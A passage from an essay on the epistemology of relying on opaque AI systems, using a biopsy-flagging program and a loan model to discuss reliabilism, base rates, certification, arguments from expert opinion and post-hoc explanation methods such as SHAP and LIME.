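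The argument also applies only where the opaque system is more accurate. Buijsman cites several studies that found no clear inverse relation between accuracy and explainability. A hospital deciding between two systems should therefore compare them before assuming that it must choose between accuracy and explainability.

Maya Krishnan argued against a general demand for interpretability in 2020, and Buijsman summarises her replies to two of the reasons for it. To the claim that decision-makers need explanations in order to be justified, Krishnan replies, as Durán does, that a sufficiently reliable procedure provides justification. To the claim that explanations are needed to detect discrimination, she replies that anyone who can see how outcomes are distributed across groups can identify a bias, and that there are ways to correct it without explaining the model.

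Krishnan seems right that people can discover a great deal from outcomes alone, but they still have to compare the outcomes with the right thing. Huang and Grote mention that health costs may be a poor measure of health needs. If an auditor checks a program's cost predictions against actual costs, the program could pass even though it underrates the needs of patients who have received little care. The auditor could find the problem by measuring needs instead, without examining the network's inner workings, but only if she knew what the program was predicting and why that might be the wrong target.

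Similarly, a network that predicted which pneumonia patients were at risk rated those with asthma as low-risk. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals treated these patients aggressively and so fewer of them died. But a doctor who took the score to mean that an asthmatic patient needed less care could have seriously harmed that patient. A defender of opaque systems can fairly say that the network was accurate about deaths under the usual treatment, and that nobody should have used it for anything else. Durán goes further and concludes that a system can be statistically accurate and draw on expert knowledge but still be unreliable for the purpose doctors have in mind.

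### What "95 percent accurate" means for one patient

Suppose the biopsy software detects 95 percent of cancerous regions (its *sensitivity*) and correctly clears 95 percent of harmless ones (its *specificity*). Suppose also that 1 percent of the regions it examines are cancerous (the *prevalence*). Out of 10,000 regions, it flags 95 of the 100 cancerous ones and 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so the share of flags that are right is:

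95 / (95 + 495) ≈ 0.16

A flag is therefore correct only about 16 percent of the time, although the software is right about 95 percent of all regions. When it clears a region, it is right more than 99.9 percent of the time. Overall accuracy is a poor guide when cancer is this rare, because a program that never flagged anything would be 99 percent accurate and would miss every cancer.

If the radiologist believes "this is cancer" whenever she sees a flag, she will be wrong about five times out of six. A reliabilist can say that her belief is unjustified, because believing flags is an unreliable process at this prevalence. She would be justified in believing that the chance of cancer is about one in six, which is still well above the threshold of just under 5 percent in the earlier biopsy example.

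The same arithmetic applies to the face classifier. About two in five of Wu and Zhang's photographs came from the "criminal" group. In a population where one person in a hundred belonged to that group, a classifier with 95 percent sensitivity and specificity would be wrong about most of the people it labelled criminal.

Accuracy can also vary between groups of patients. Suppose that out of 1,000 cases, 900 are of a common kind and 100 are of a rare kind. The software is right about 873 of the common cases (97 percent) and 77 of the rare ones (77 percent). It is therefore right in 950 cases overall, and the manufacturer can truthfully advertise 95 percent accuracy. But for a patient with a rare case, 77 percent looks like the relevant figure.

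She also belongs to many other groups. She might be over seventy, have unusually dense tissue and have been scanned on an older machine, and the software's accuracy may differ for each group and each combination of groups. Statisticians call this the *reference class* problem, and epistemologists call it the *generality problem*. Conee and Feldman argue that reliabilists have to solve it. Every belief results from a sequence of events that happens only once, and a single event has no success rate. To call the process reliable, one has to treat it as an instance of a general type, such as "believing the software" or "believing the software's flags about dense tissue". These types have different success rates, so whether the radiologist is justified seems to depend on how one describes what she did.

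One reply, along the lines James Beebe proposed in 2004, is to divide cases by whatever affects the success rate and to stop when no further division changes it. Julien Dutant and Erik Olsson object that some further factor always makes a difference, so the division continues until each type contains only true beliefs or only false ones. Every true belief would then be justified and every false one unjustified, and reliability would no longer explain anything.

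In practice, narrowing the group soon leaves too few cases for a precise estimate. If the software is right about 77 of 100 rare cases, its true success rate for such cases is probably between 68 and 84 percent. If only ten of those patients are over seventy, and it is right about seven of them, the true rate for that group could be anywhere from about 40 to 90 percent. A narrower group resembles the patient more closely but gives the radiologist a less precise estimate. A sensible compromise is to use the narrowest group with enough evidence, and to treat any known difference between the patient and that group as a reason for caution.

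Doctors sometimes apply the results of a drug trial to a patient who is older than the people in it, but they usually have some idea of which characteristics matter. If they know that the kidneys clear a drug, for example, they worry about patients with kidney disease. When nobody knows what a piece of software responds to in a scan, it is hard to know which groups to test separately. The make of scanner might matter more than the patient's age, and a hospital that never thought to compare scanners would not find out. An explanation can help people choose the right groups, although they can test those groups without one once they have chosen them.

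### Cases unlike the training data

A track record covers only past cases, and Huang and Grote list two common ways in which a model that performed very well in development may fail in use. The distribution of cases may change over time, or the model may have relied on confounding information, such as a trace left by the scanner. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, had some success in the United States, although reports suggest that IBM exaggerated this success. When hospitals in South Korea and Denmark adopted the system, only a fraction of its outputs matched the judgement of local clinicians. Durán concludes that algorithms may be reliable only locally.

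Small changes in the input can be enough to make an accurate system fail. In 2019, Michael Alcorn and colleagues showed an image classifier pictures of vehicles in unusual poses, and it misidentified them in 97 percent of the poses. It labelled an overturned school bus a snowplough. The classifier had been very accurate on ordinary views of the same vehicles, and its confidence scores were often just as high when it was wrong.

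Reliabilists can reply that the software only needs to be reliable for the cases it is used on, since nothing is reliable everywhere. Human eyesight is poor in the dark, but that is no reason to doubt it at noon. This reply seems right, but people generally know when it is dark, whereas a radiologist may be unable to see that a scan is unlike those in the training data.

Hospitals can reduce this risk by testing the software on their own patients before they use it, monitoring its errors afterwards, and installing tools that detect unusual inputs. According to Huang and Grote, some philosophers think these measures work better than explanations, which they consider most useful as a sanity check. Grote likewise argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity matters in medicine insofar as it stops people from making sure that a model generalises to new cases, or from combining its output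 well with a clinician's judgement. The objection therefore shows that a track record from elsewhere, or from three years ago, may be weak evidence about the patient in front of the radiologist, but not that she needs to understand the network.

### Rare errors that matter more than their number

Two programs with the same error rate can make very different mistakes. One might miss a few tiny, ambiguous lesions, while the other occasionally misses an obvious tumour. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán 2025) considers an objection of this kind from Humphreys, who holds that reliability depends on the quality of outputs as well as on how often they are accurate. Humphreys argues that egregious misrepresentations, which he calls "statistically insignificant but serious errors", should affect our assessment of an algorithm however rarely they occur.

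Schmidt and Blatt offer reliabilists a way to accommodate the part of the worry that is about consequences. They argue that the success rate a process needs to count as reliable rises with the moral stakes. They draw on a well-known example from epistemology in which you drive past a crowded bank on Friday and remember that it opens on Saturdays. You seem to know that the bank will be open tomorrow if little depends on paying in your cheque this week, but if a delay would be disastrous, it seems that you ought to check. Philosophers disagree about whether the stakes can affect knowledge, and someone who denies it could say that you know the bank will be open but should check anyway. Either way, a success rate that is good enough for sorting holiday photographs may be too low for diagnosing cancer, and false alarms and missed cancers may need separate limits.

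Raising the threshold only partly answers the objection, because an absurd error is also evidence about how a system works. If the software misses an obvious tumour, the radiologist has reason to suspect that it responds to something other than what she looks for, and that it may fail again in ways she cannot predict. She would react similarly to a colleague who was usually right but once mistook a rib for a tumour, though she could ask the colleague what happened.

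### Reliability that nobody present can vouch for

Suppose a hospital inherits a diagnostic program from a company that has closed. The program has no documentation or test results, and nobody has tracked its errors, but it is in fact right 99 percent of the time. If a radiologist simply believes its first output, the simplest form of reliabilism implies that she is justified, because a reliable process produced her belief. Yet she would seem reckless to most people. Laurence BonJour made the same objection to reliabilism in 1980 with the example of a man who is a reliable clairvoyant but has no reason to think so.

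Some reliabilists accept the implication and say that the radiologist is justified but does not know it. This may be adequate for a theory of knowledge, but it does not help a hospital choose between two programs, because the hospital can act only on what it has reason to believe about them. Durán and Formanek therefore require people to give reasons for thinking that the process is reliable. Schmidt and Blatt call the resulting theory a hybrid. It requires both an *external* justification (the process is reliable) and an *internal* one (the person has reasons to believe that it is).

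Few users could assemble those reasons themselves. The radiologist cannot rerun the manufacturer's tests, and the patient can do even less. Huang and Grote propose a division of labour in which experts produce the warrant by validating, auditing and monitoring the model, while everyone else is entitled to assurance that this work is done to proper standards. They compare this to how the public relies on science. The burden of proof lies with the developers and the institutions that use the model.

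Schmidt and Blatt give this task to *certifiers*, institutions that test systems against recognised standards and are themselves open to public scrutiny. The certifier should examine both how the system performs and how people use it, and should certify the users' training. It also needs a "construction model", which lists the system's main components and design choices, the problems the developers foresee and what they have done about them. Schmidt and Blatt take this requirement from Alvarado's argument that understanding the sources and nature of a system's possible errors requires some knowledge of its inner workings, so computational reliabilism still requires some transparency.

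This seems a good answer for most users, who rely on certified lifts and medicines in the same way. But it depends on the certifier being reliable, and a certificate applies only to a particular version of a system and a particular use. If the manufacturer has updated the software since the tests, or the hospital uses it on children when the certifier tested it only on adults, the radiologist again has nobody to vouch for the system.

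### Justifying the belief to a colleague

Suppose the software is reliable, a competent body has certified it for this use, and the radiologist knows this. She is then justified in believing that the region has roughly a one-in-six chance of being cancerous. Her colleague looks at the same scan, sees nothing suspicious, and asks why she thinks so.

Reliabilists have an answer, since the radiologist can cite the certificate, the error rates and the hospital's own results. Her colleague can check these reasons, and they are much better than "I have learned to go along with it". But *Who is afraid of black box algorithms*, Durán's 2021 paper with Karin Jongsma, acknowledges in a line quoted by Buijsman that computational reliabilism "makes no attempts to solve" opacity. The radiologist would give exactly the same reasons for any other flagged region in the same group of patients, because they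 concern the software and don't explain what on this scan suggests cancer.

That matters most when the doctor and the AI system disagree. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) considers whether computational reliabilism could settle such disagreements in favour of whichever is more reliable. It concludes that the theory cannot do this at present, and notes that most writers do not go so far as to say that AI systems are better judges than human experts.

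Even when both error rates are known, whether to trust the software or the colleague can depend on which class of cases the rates describe. Suppose the colleague is right in about 90 percent of all cases and the software in about 95 percent, and that their errors are independent. When they disagree, one of them must be right, and it is the software about 68 percent of the time. But suppose this is one of the rare cases, in which the software is right only 77 percent of the time and the colleague still 90 percent. Then the software is right in only about 27 percent of their disagreements. So the two radiologists first have to agree on what kind of case they are looking at.

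The assumption that the errors are independent is also doubtful, since people and software may find the same scans difficult. It would be better to test people and software together. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) proposes treating *complementarity*, where a person and a system do better together than either does alone, as a further reliability indicator within Durán's framework. A hospital could record how past disagreements turned out, including how often a biopsy found cancer where the software had flagged a region and the radiologist had seen nothing. This record would give the colleague a reason that bears directly on their dispute, but it would not show him what the software had detected.

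## What argumentation theory says about appeals to an unexplained source

The radiologist can give her colleague error rates and a record of past disagreements, but she cannot say what the software detected on this scan. Whether he should accept her conclusion anyway is a question for argumentation theory, the study of how people support, question and accept claims when they reason with one another. Formal logic deals mostly with arguments whose premises guarantee the conclusion. Argumentation theorists also study everyday arguments, in which good premises make a conclusion acceptable until someone gives a reason to doubt it. They pay particular attention to who has to prove what. A person who makes a claim normally has to defend it when somebody asks a relevant question.

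### Where the support for an AI output comes from

In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), the British philosopher Stephen Toulmin proposed a model of argument that theorists still use. A speaker makes a *claim*, and a listener asks what it is based on. She answers with *data*, the facts she relies on. If the listener asks how those facts bear on the claim, she supplies a *warrant*, a general statement that permits the step from the data to the claim. If he doubts the warrant, she gives its *backing*, the evidence or rules that support it.

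In Toulmin's example, the claim is that Harry is a British subject, and the data are that he was born in Bermuda. The warrant is that people born in Bermuda are generally British subjects, and the backing is the nationality law of the time. Toulmin added a *qualifier*, such as "presumably", and a *rebuttal*, which states exceptions, such as that Harry might have become an American citizen.

A radiologist who finds an irregular edge on a scan can supply all these parts. A flag from the software is only a claim. The network computed it from the scan, so in a sense the scan is the data, but nobody can say which features counted. The network's weights serve as a warrant, but nobody can turn them into a general statement that a colleague could dispute. The radiologist therefore has to make a different argument, with the flag as the data. The table compares the two arguments, using the earlier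 illustration in which one flag in six is correct.

| Part | Argument from the scan | Argument from the software |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The region may well be cancerous | There is about a one-in-six chance that the region is cancerous |
| Data | It has an irregular edge and was absent from last year's scan | The software flagged it |
| Warrant | New regions with irregular edges are often cancerous | About one in six of the regions that the software flags in patients like this one are cancerous |
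| Backing | Studies that compared scans with laboratory results | Validation tests and the hospital's own records, among other signs of reliability |
| Exceptions | A recent operation may have left a scar there | The patient or the scanner may differ from those in the tests |

In the argument from the software, the warrant and the backing are facts about the software and its testing, not about the patient's tissue. The colleague can object that the tests were too small or covered the wrong patients, but not that the edge looks smooth to him, because the edge is not part of the argument.

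The exceptions are also vaguer. A doctor who knows that the argument depends on an irregular edge will think to ask about scars, but an unexplained flag doesn't point her to that question.

### The argument from expert opinion

The argument from the software resembles an appeal to an expert, which logic textbooks long treated as a fallacy. Walton (2014), in *On a razor's edge*, regards such appeals as reasonable but *defeasible*, meaning that they support a conclusion for the time being and that new information can make them fail. He calls a common pattern of reasoning an *argumentation scheme*. His scheme for the argument from expert opinion, which dates from 1989, runs roughly as follows:

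1. The source is an expert in a certain field.
2. The source asserts a certain proposition.
3. The proposition belongs to that field.
4. So the proposition is plausibly true.

Walton treats the step to the conclusion as a presumption, not as a logical guarantee or a statement of probability. A listener may act on this presumption unless there is evidence to the contrary.

Moti Mizrahi argued in 2013 that experts do not deserve this presumption, because studies show that they are only slightly more accurate than chance. Freedman had reported in 2010 that about two-thirds of the findings in leading medical journals turned out to be wrong. Walton takes such results seriously, but concludes that people should question experts more rather than treat appeals to them as worthless. He also objects that Mizrahi considers only the simplest form of the argument, "the expert says so, therefore it is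 so". A radiologist who orders a biopsy merely because the software recommended it is using that form.

To help people question experts, Walton and two co-authors gave six critical questions in 2008:

- *Expertise*: How credible is the source as an expert?
- *Field*: Is the source an expert in the field to which the claim belongs?
- *Opinion*: What did the source assert, and does it imply the claim?
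- *Trustworthiness*: Is the source personally reliable?
- *Consistency*: Does the claim agree with what other experts say?
- *Backup evidence*: Does the assertion rest on evidence?

If a question needs an answer and gets none, the argument fails, at least for the moment. Who has to supply evidence depends on the question. In a version that Walton developed with Thomas Gordon for computer models of argument, a person who appeals to an expert has to produce backup evidence whenever the listener asks for it. But a listener who doubts that the expert is reliable, or who thinks that other experts disagree, has to support the doubt. Without that support, the person appealing to the expert can simply assert that the expert is reliable.

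### Putting the questions to the biopsy software

Validation records are good evidence on the expertise question because they give the software's sensitivity and specificity, and most patients never learn that much about a doctor.

The same records help answer the field question because they show which kinds of patient and scan the tests covered. A human specialist usually knows roughly where her competence ends and can say when a case lies outside it. A network may return a score for any image of the right format, including a scan of the wrong organ, so the hospital has to set limits on the network's use.

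The opinion question is easy to overlook because "biopsy" seems clear, but the word could mean that the region is probably cancerous, that it resembles regions that radiologists sent for biopsy in the past, or that the chance of cancer exceeds some threshold. A colleague could explain which she meant. Error rates alone don't show which meaning applies to the software's output, so its users need documents that state how the developers labelled the training scans and what score triggers a flag.

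Trustworthiness is harder to apply to software. Walton's more detailed questions include whether an expert is biased, honest and conscientious, and software has no motives that could make it dishonest or careless, though its makers do. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (Bell 2026), a master's thesis on how far ideas about human testimony apply to AI, lists features of AI systems that have no counterpart in human witnesses, including their makers' lapses and biases and the possibility that someone has hacked them. Independent tests are better evidence on these points than the manufacturer's own validation records, which are weak because the manufacturer wants to sell the software.

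The rule that doubters must first support their doubts also seems wrong for software. Patients can presume that a licensed doctor is reliable because medical schools and licensing boards have already checked. The institutions that check software are newer and less proven, so it seems fairer to put the burden of proof on developers and the institutions that use their programs, as Huang and Grote do.

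In the biopsy case, the answer to the consistency question counts against the software, because two radiologists saw nothing suspicious on the scan. If their view were enough to defeat the argument, the software could never help find a cancer that radiologists miss. To decide how much weight to give the disagreement, the radiologist needs the hospital's record of past disagreements between the software and radiologists, because the manufacturer's validation report may not cover them.

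The backup evidence question causes the most trouble. When a colleague asks an expert for evidence, he wants something he can inspect, such as the edge she noticed. Neither the opaque system nor further tests of its accuracy can provide that. Tests can at most show that the flags rest on the right sort of evidence, for example by checking that the system gives the same results across different scanners and hospitals. This only partly answers the colleague, who learns that there is probably evidence but not what it is. On a strict reading of the scheme, he could reject the argument for that reason.

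### Black box arguments

In 2008, the communication scholar Sally Jackson described a similar problem in public debates. She uses the term *black box argument* for a part of an argument whose conclusion is available to the participants in a particular discussion but whose reasoning they cannot examine. She borrowed the image from Bruno Latour, who used it for scientific results so well established that researchers build on them without re-examining them, such as the double-helix structure of DNA.

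Jackson's example is the dispute over sex education in the United States during George W. Bush's presidency. The federal government funded programmes that taught only abstinence, and critics cited scientific research against them, including a systematic review that Underhill, Montgomery and Operario published in the *BMJ* in 2007. A systematic review gathers the studies on a question that meet stated criteria and assesses them together. Theirs concluded that abstinence-only programmes did not seem to affect the risk of HIV infection in high-income countries.

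Most people in the public dispute could not judge whether the reviewers had searched properly, chosen the right trials or analysed them correctly. They could accept the conclusion or reject the method outright. According to Jackson, deciding to rely on such a black box is to that extent a matter of faith.

But the review was a black box only within that discussion. Another specialist could read the methods, repeat the search and object to the choice of trials. She might find further black boxes, such as the statistical tests, but other specialists could explain those. The radiologists can also read the software's validation study, but it tests a network that nobody can explain the way specialists can explain a statistical test.

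The review also could not settle what the government should fund. The Bush administration wanted programmes that effectively promoted abstinence, while health scientists wanted programmes that improved recognised public health outcomes. Jackson acknowledges that this was the core of the disagreement. Similarly, two radiologists may agree that a region has a one-in-six chance of being cancerous and still disagree about whether a frail patient should have a biopsy. If the software displays only "biopsy", they may not notice that the manufacturer has already decided what probability justifies one. Displaying the probability would leave that decision to them and the patient.

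Jackson says that one can regard a black box argument as an ordinary appeal to authority. On this view, theorists have nothing fundamentally new to explain, and what they know about judging authorities applies to each new kind of box. Walton's questions therefore apply to AI, and an appeal to an AI's output is weak if the important questions have no answers, however advanced the technology.

Jackson also offers a more interesting reading, in which black boxes are an evolving technology for reaching conclusions and making them broadly acceptable. People invented the randomised trial and the systematic review, much as engineers invent machines, and such inventions need both a theory of how they work and an assessment of how well they work in practice. In *Deference, Distrust, And Delegation*, Jackson (2014) pursues this idea by treating argument as something people design, and applies it to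 weighing expert advice in controversies such as the one over childhood vaccination.

If AI systems are inventions of this kind, it matters less whether they resemble a human authority. A hospital would want to know which problems the software solves, how it fails, who can inspect it and what happens after an error. The hospital could also design how staff use the software, such as by requiring a second radiologist to review any flag that the first one finds baffling.

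This approach is more useful to a hospital, but it doesn't make the standard easier to meet. Jackson and Dale Brashers wrote in 2003 that leaving a statistical test unquestioned is as reasonable as the theory behind the test. Statisticians can explain when a standard test will mislead, such as when the observations influence one another. According to Duede's *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* (2022), scientists do not yet understand how deep learning models (neural networks with many layers) generalise to new cases, or when they do so badly. Without such a theory, the hospital has to rely more on testing.

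People can also agree to use a black box before they need it. Pragma-dialectics, a school of argumentation theory that treats argument as a discussion with rules for resolving disagreements, counts an appeal to authority as sound if the parties accept the authority and use it in a suitable context. Two radiologists might agree to follow the software whenever they cannot settle a case, and neither could then object when the other appealed to it. But people can agree on a bad authority, which is also a problem for Perelman's emphasis on assent. The patient, moreover, took no part in the radiologists' agreement.

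### Choosing between rival sources

Suppose the hospital is considering two programs that often disagree. Goldman, whose defence of reliabilism appeared in 1979, discussed the human version of this problem in 2001. He wanted to know how a novice could reasonably decide which of two rival experts to believe, and he listed five sources of evidence:

- the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against each other's
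- agreement from other experts
- appraisals by people who assess experts, including the credentials they award
- evidence of the experts' interests and biases
- the experts' track records

A novice can use a track record even in a field she doesn't understand, because some predictions later become easy to check. It takes an astronomer to calculate when an eclipse will occur, but anyone in the right place can see whether it does. Similarly, a laboratory can use a biopsy to check the software's flag without knowing anything about neural networks.

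Bell argues that consensus, track record and evidence of bias help people choose between AI systems, just as they help people choose between experts. All three bear on how likely a source is to be correct, even if it has no intentions or beliefs.

Consensus can be weak evidence when the sources are not independent. Goldman pointed out that a guru's followers add no support to the guru's opinion if they would have repeated whatever he said. Likewise, if two programs agree because their developers trained them on the same scans, their agreement is poor evidence that both are right.

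A patient who cannot follow two doctors' reasoning may still notice that one answers every objection while the other changes the subject. Goldman thought that a novice could treat skill in answering objections as indirect evidence of expertise. Two opaque programs produce only different scores, with no arguments for her to compare. If their records are equally good, the hospital may have no reasonable way to decide which is right about a particular scan.

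### Treating opaque AI as an expert

Amber Ross (not the Ross who surveyed the proof paradox) argues in *AI and the expert* (2022) that deference to human experts can serve as a blueprint for using opaque AI. Discussions of double standards usually compare AI with an ordinary person, who should be able to explain a decision in terms most people understand. Ross thinks specialists are a better comparison. People rightly leave their homes before a hurricane even though they could not follow the meteorologists' reasoning.

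Ross considers this reasonable because institutions certify experts and can withdraw the certificates, and because independent experts regularly reach the same conclusions. She argues that transparency is mainly a way to establish that a source is trustworthy, so other ways of establishing trustworthiness could replace it.

She takes her conditions from John Hardwig, who defended deference to experts in 1985. Hardwig's layperson has not done the expert's reasoning, could not do it, and cannot assess the evidence. Even so, the layperson can have good reason to believe that the expert has good reasons. Ross's versions for opaque AI are:

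1. Neither people nor transparent models have done the task on the scale at which the opaque system will do it.
2. Transparent models cannot, in practice, do the task.
3. Nobody can satisfactorily explain the opaque system in the time available.

Bell shows that without the mention of scale, people could rely on an opaque system for any task that nobody had got round to doing, even one they could easily do themselves. Where the consequences are ethically significant, Ross also requires the benefits of success to outweigh both the harm of failure and the harm of leaving the task undone.

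These conditions are stricter than the comparison with experts suggests. The biopsy software might fail the condition about scale, because radiologists already read large numbers of scans. It might also fail the condition about transparent models. Ross quotes Cynthia Rudin, who wrote in 2019 that she had not yet come across a high-stakes application that required a complete black box. Ross accepts that many existing uses of opaque AI may not qualify.

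Certifying opaque AI is also difficult. Medical licensing has had a long time to prove its worth, whereas Ross concedes that society's experience with opaque AI is short and "checkered". She suggests, very tentatively, measuring a network's experience in *epochs*, or complete passes through its training data, instead of years. This doesn't seem promising, since repeated passes through the same scans do not show how a network will perform on new patients. Her proposal to build several models with different designs and training data, and see whether they reach the same conclusions, is much better. It also meets Goldman's worry about followers who merely repeat what they have heard.

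### How much weight to give the output

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, considers the view that users should set aside their own judgement when a system deserves to count as an authority. A radiologist may seem likely to make more mistakes if she mixes her own reasons with the output of a reliably more accurate system than if she simply adopts that output.

Lange rejects this view, partly because a system that is usually right can still have missed something the user knows. He proposes that the output should be a reason that users add to their own. They should defer by default to a system of proven superiority, but withhold or reconsider deference in four situations:

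- the question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors
- a comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees
- the user has independent evidence that the system plausibly did not consider

A calculation shows how much the user's own evidence can matter. In the earlier illustration, 95 of the 590 flagged regions were cancerous, or about 16 percent. Suppose the radiologist learns that this patient once had an operation at the flagged spot, and that harmless regions are four times as likely as cancerous ones to lie on a surgical scar. The odds of cancer fall from 95 to 495 to 95 to 1,980, so the probability is now:

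95 / (95 + 1,980) ≈ 0.046

That is slightly below the threshold of 1/21, or about 4.8 percent, at which a biopsy became worthwhile in the earlier example. If the radiologist had set aside her own knowledge, she would have ordered a biopsy that the full evidence doesn't support.

But she can multiply the odds in this way only if the software flags regions on scars at the same rates as other regions. If it already allows for scars, a flag on a scar is stronger evidence than an ordinary flag, and by discounting it herself she counts the scar twice. A human colleague could tell her whether he had taken the scar into account, but for an opaque system she would need test results from patients with scars. Lange's condition about evidence the system did not consider is therefore easy to apply to last year's scan, if the software never received it, but hard to apply to anything visible in the image.

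Lange's condition about disagreement could also stop the radiologist from deferring in just the cases where the software might find something people miss. On his view, the flag still counts as a reason for a biopsy even when the radiologist does not defer to the software. He expects few current systems to qualify as authorities, although narrow medical-imaging systems can come close if they have passed rigorous clinical validation and give clinicians a way to question odd results.

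### Neither an instrument nor an expert

Duede doubts that the usual reasons for relying on experts apply to deep learning. He thinks scientists can be justified in relying on it, but not by its success on test data alone. One of his reasons is *underspecification*, which means that training can produce many networks that score equally well on the test data but behave differently in use. Opacity makes it hard to tell which ones to discard.

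He then considers whether a deep learning model is like a scientific instrument. Some instruments work by a physical process. In a Geiger counter, a particle of radiation knocks an electron loose in a gas, and that electron frees others, producing a measurable charge. Scientists may rely on such a device without understanding it if they have good reason to think that a regular physical process connects it with the world. Seventeenth-century astronomers, for example, relied on telescopes before anyone had an adequate theory of lenses. Other instruments, such as computer simulations, carry out a procedure based on principles that their users know and can defend.

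Duede argues that a deep learning model fits neither description. It runs on a physical computer, but a mathematical function determines its output, not a direct causal connection with the thing it describes. It also carries out a procedure, but nobody knows what principles the procedure embodies or when they apply.

The model doesn't fit the description of an expert either. Duede calls the evidence and reasoning for a claim *first-order* reasons, and facts such as an expert's reputation *higher-order* reasons. A physicist may believe a theorem because a respected mathematician proved it and other mathematicians reviewed the proof. These higher-order reasons are good only because there is a proof and somebody has been able to check it. Duede quotes Hardwig's remark that a chain of appeals to authority has to end with someone who possesses the necessary evidence. Even if a network has reasons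 of some sort, no one can evaluate them, so a chain that ends with the network doesn't meet this requirement.

This is a serious objection to applying Hardwig's account to AI. The public cannot follow the reasoning behind a hurricane forecast, but other meteorologists can, and they would probably object if it were nonsense. Ross's certifying institutions could examine how often an opaque system is right, but not the quality of its reasoning. Bell defends Ross's comparison by treating an expert's reasoning and an AI system's process for producing an output as similar enough for this purpose. But Duede thinks the AI system's process cannot be checked in the way an expert's reasoning can.

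Duede's case against instruments is less convincing. The patient's tissue affects the scan, and the scan determines the software's output, so a tumour can cause the software to flag it. Astronomers learned the limits of their telescopes partly by testing them, and a hospital can test software too. The difference seems to be how far one can generalise from such tests. Mercury expands in a regular way when heated, so we can learn a great deal about a thermometer from a few careful measurements. A network can give the right answer for one scan and the wrong one for another that looks almost the same, so justifying the same confidence in it takes many more tests on more varied cases.

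Human experts cannot always state their reasons either, as when a radiologist says only that a shadow "looks wrong". Her colleague might reasonably take the hunch seriously if her hunches had often been right. But he could also ask her where it looks wrong, or whether it still would if the scar were not there. With the software, he has to experiment instead, for example by altering part of the image to see whether the flag disappears. Duede considers such methods promising but immature, and thinks they provide a new kind of justification that is neither an expert's nor an instrument's.

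### Accepting a conclusion provisionally

The radiologist cannot demand that her colleague accept the flag as he might accept the opinion of a specialist who has explained her reasons, but he can accept it provisionally. On Walton's account, an argument from expert opinion stands as long as the relevant critical questions have adequate answers, and it becomes stronger as it withstands more of them. By the same standard, records and independent tests can support a conclusion from the software that nobody can explain.

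Suppose the colleague asks whether the tests covered a scanner that the hospital installed last month. If nobody knows, he may withhold acceptance until someone finds out. If the hospital then tests the software on scans from the new machine and finds the same error rates, the burden returns to him. He has to accept the conclusion for now or raise another relevant question, and cannot just repeat that the software might be wrong. A later update from the manufacturer could reopen the matter.

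Nobody can show the doctor what on this scan suggests cancer, so the backup evidence question remains unanswered. Until it is answered, he need only accept that the region belongs to a group of which about one in six are cancerous. That justifies offering the patient a biopsy, if nothing else about her lowers the odds, but not operating without one.

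## Whether explanations produced by or for an AI system count as reasons

Developers often attach an explanation to an opaque system's conclusion, and it can look like the backup evidence that the radiologist's colleague asked for. The scan software might list the features that raised its score, or a language model might write that the region has an irregular edge. The radiologist needs to know whether such an explanation accurately describes what produced the output, and whether it supports the conclusion, before she treats it as a reason for the biopsy.

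An explanation can justify a decision without showing why it was made, or the reverse. Berman's doctoral thesis on explanatory dialogue, *What do you base that conclusion on?* (2026), gives an example that involves no AI. A social insurance agency rejects Oliver's application for sickness benefit and tells him that he could do other kinds of work despite his condition. In fact, the caseworker suspects him of faking his symptoms because he lives in a neighbourhood with repeated reports of welfare fraud. The stated reason may be a good argument for rejecting him, but the actual reason is his address, which is a poor argument. If Oliver proves that he cannot do any other work, he has answered a reason that played no part in the decision.

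*Argumentation Theoretical Frameworks for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Demollin, Shaheen and colleagues, 2020) reports Walton's view that an explanation helps someone understand a conclusion she already accepts, whereas an argument aims to persuade her of one she disputes. The radiologist's colleague disputes the flag, so an account of how the software produced it will help him only if it also gives him information about the tissue.

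### Dividing a score among its features

*Feature attribution* divides a system's output among the pieces of information, or features, that went into it. Tajouri and colleagues illustrate it with a bank's model that estimates the probability that an applicant will fail to repay a loan. One applicant has a low income, two recent defaults and a stable job. The model gives her 0.8, which is above the bank's limit, so the bank turns her down. A widely used method called SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) starts from a base value, the model's average output across the dataset, and adds a contribution for each feature:

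0.4 (base value) + 0.2 (low income) + 0.3 (recent defaults) − 0.1 (stable job) = 0.8

SHAP calculates each feature's contribution by adding the features one at a time and measuring how much each changes the expected output. Because the change can depend on which features have already been added, SHAP averages it over every possible order.

That averaging can hide how the features work together. Suppose two banks use different models, which give these expected outputs as information about the applicant comes in:

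| Information included | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Low income only | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Recent defaults only | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Low income and recent defaults | 0.9 | 0.9 |

In both models, a stable job then subtracts 0.1. At Bank A, low income adds 0.2 whether it comes before or after the defaults. At Bank B, it adds nothing if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second, so its average is also 0.2. The same averaging gives the defaults 0.3 at both banks. The applicant would so receive the same explanation from each bank, although low income alone counts against people at Bank A and makes no difference on average at Bank B.

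The explanation is accurate in that the contributions add up to the output, but it doesn't show the applicant how the model combined the features. Averaging the size of each feature's contribution over many applicants ranks the features for the whole model. In Tajouri and colleagues' example, the averages are 0.55 for recent defaults, 0.35 for income and 0.22 for the job. This ranking gives even less information about any one applicant, because it doesn't show whether each feature raised or lowered the output.

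### Copying the system with a simpler model

Another common method, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), builds a *local surrogate*, a simple model that imitates the opaque one for cases close to the one in question. The method makes many slightly altered copies of the applicant's data, obtains the network's score for each copy, and fits a simple formula to the results. In Tajouri and colleagues' example, the formula is:

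local score = 0.7 × recent defaults − 0.3 × income + 0.2 × age

The formula describes the surrogate, which may fit the network badly for an applicant whose circumstances are very different. The bank can test the fit by comparing the two models on fresh copies. Even a perfect match would show only that the two models give the same outputs for such applicants, not that they reach them in the same way. Like counterfactual explanations, which state what change in the input would have altered the result, a surrogate describes how the network responds but not how it works internally.

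Such post-hoc explanations are still useful to a critic. If the formula shows that the score rises with age, the applicant has grounds to ask whether the bank should use her age at all.

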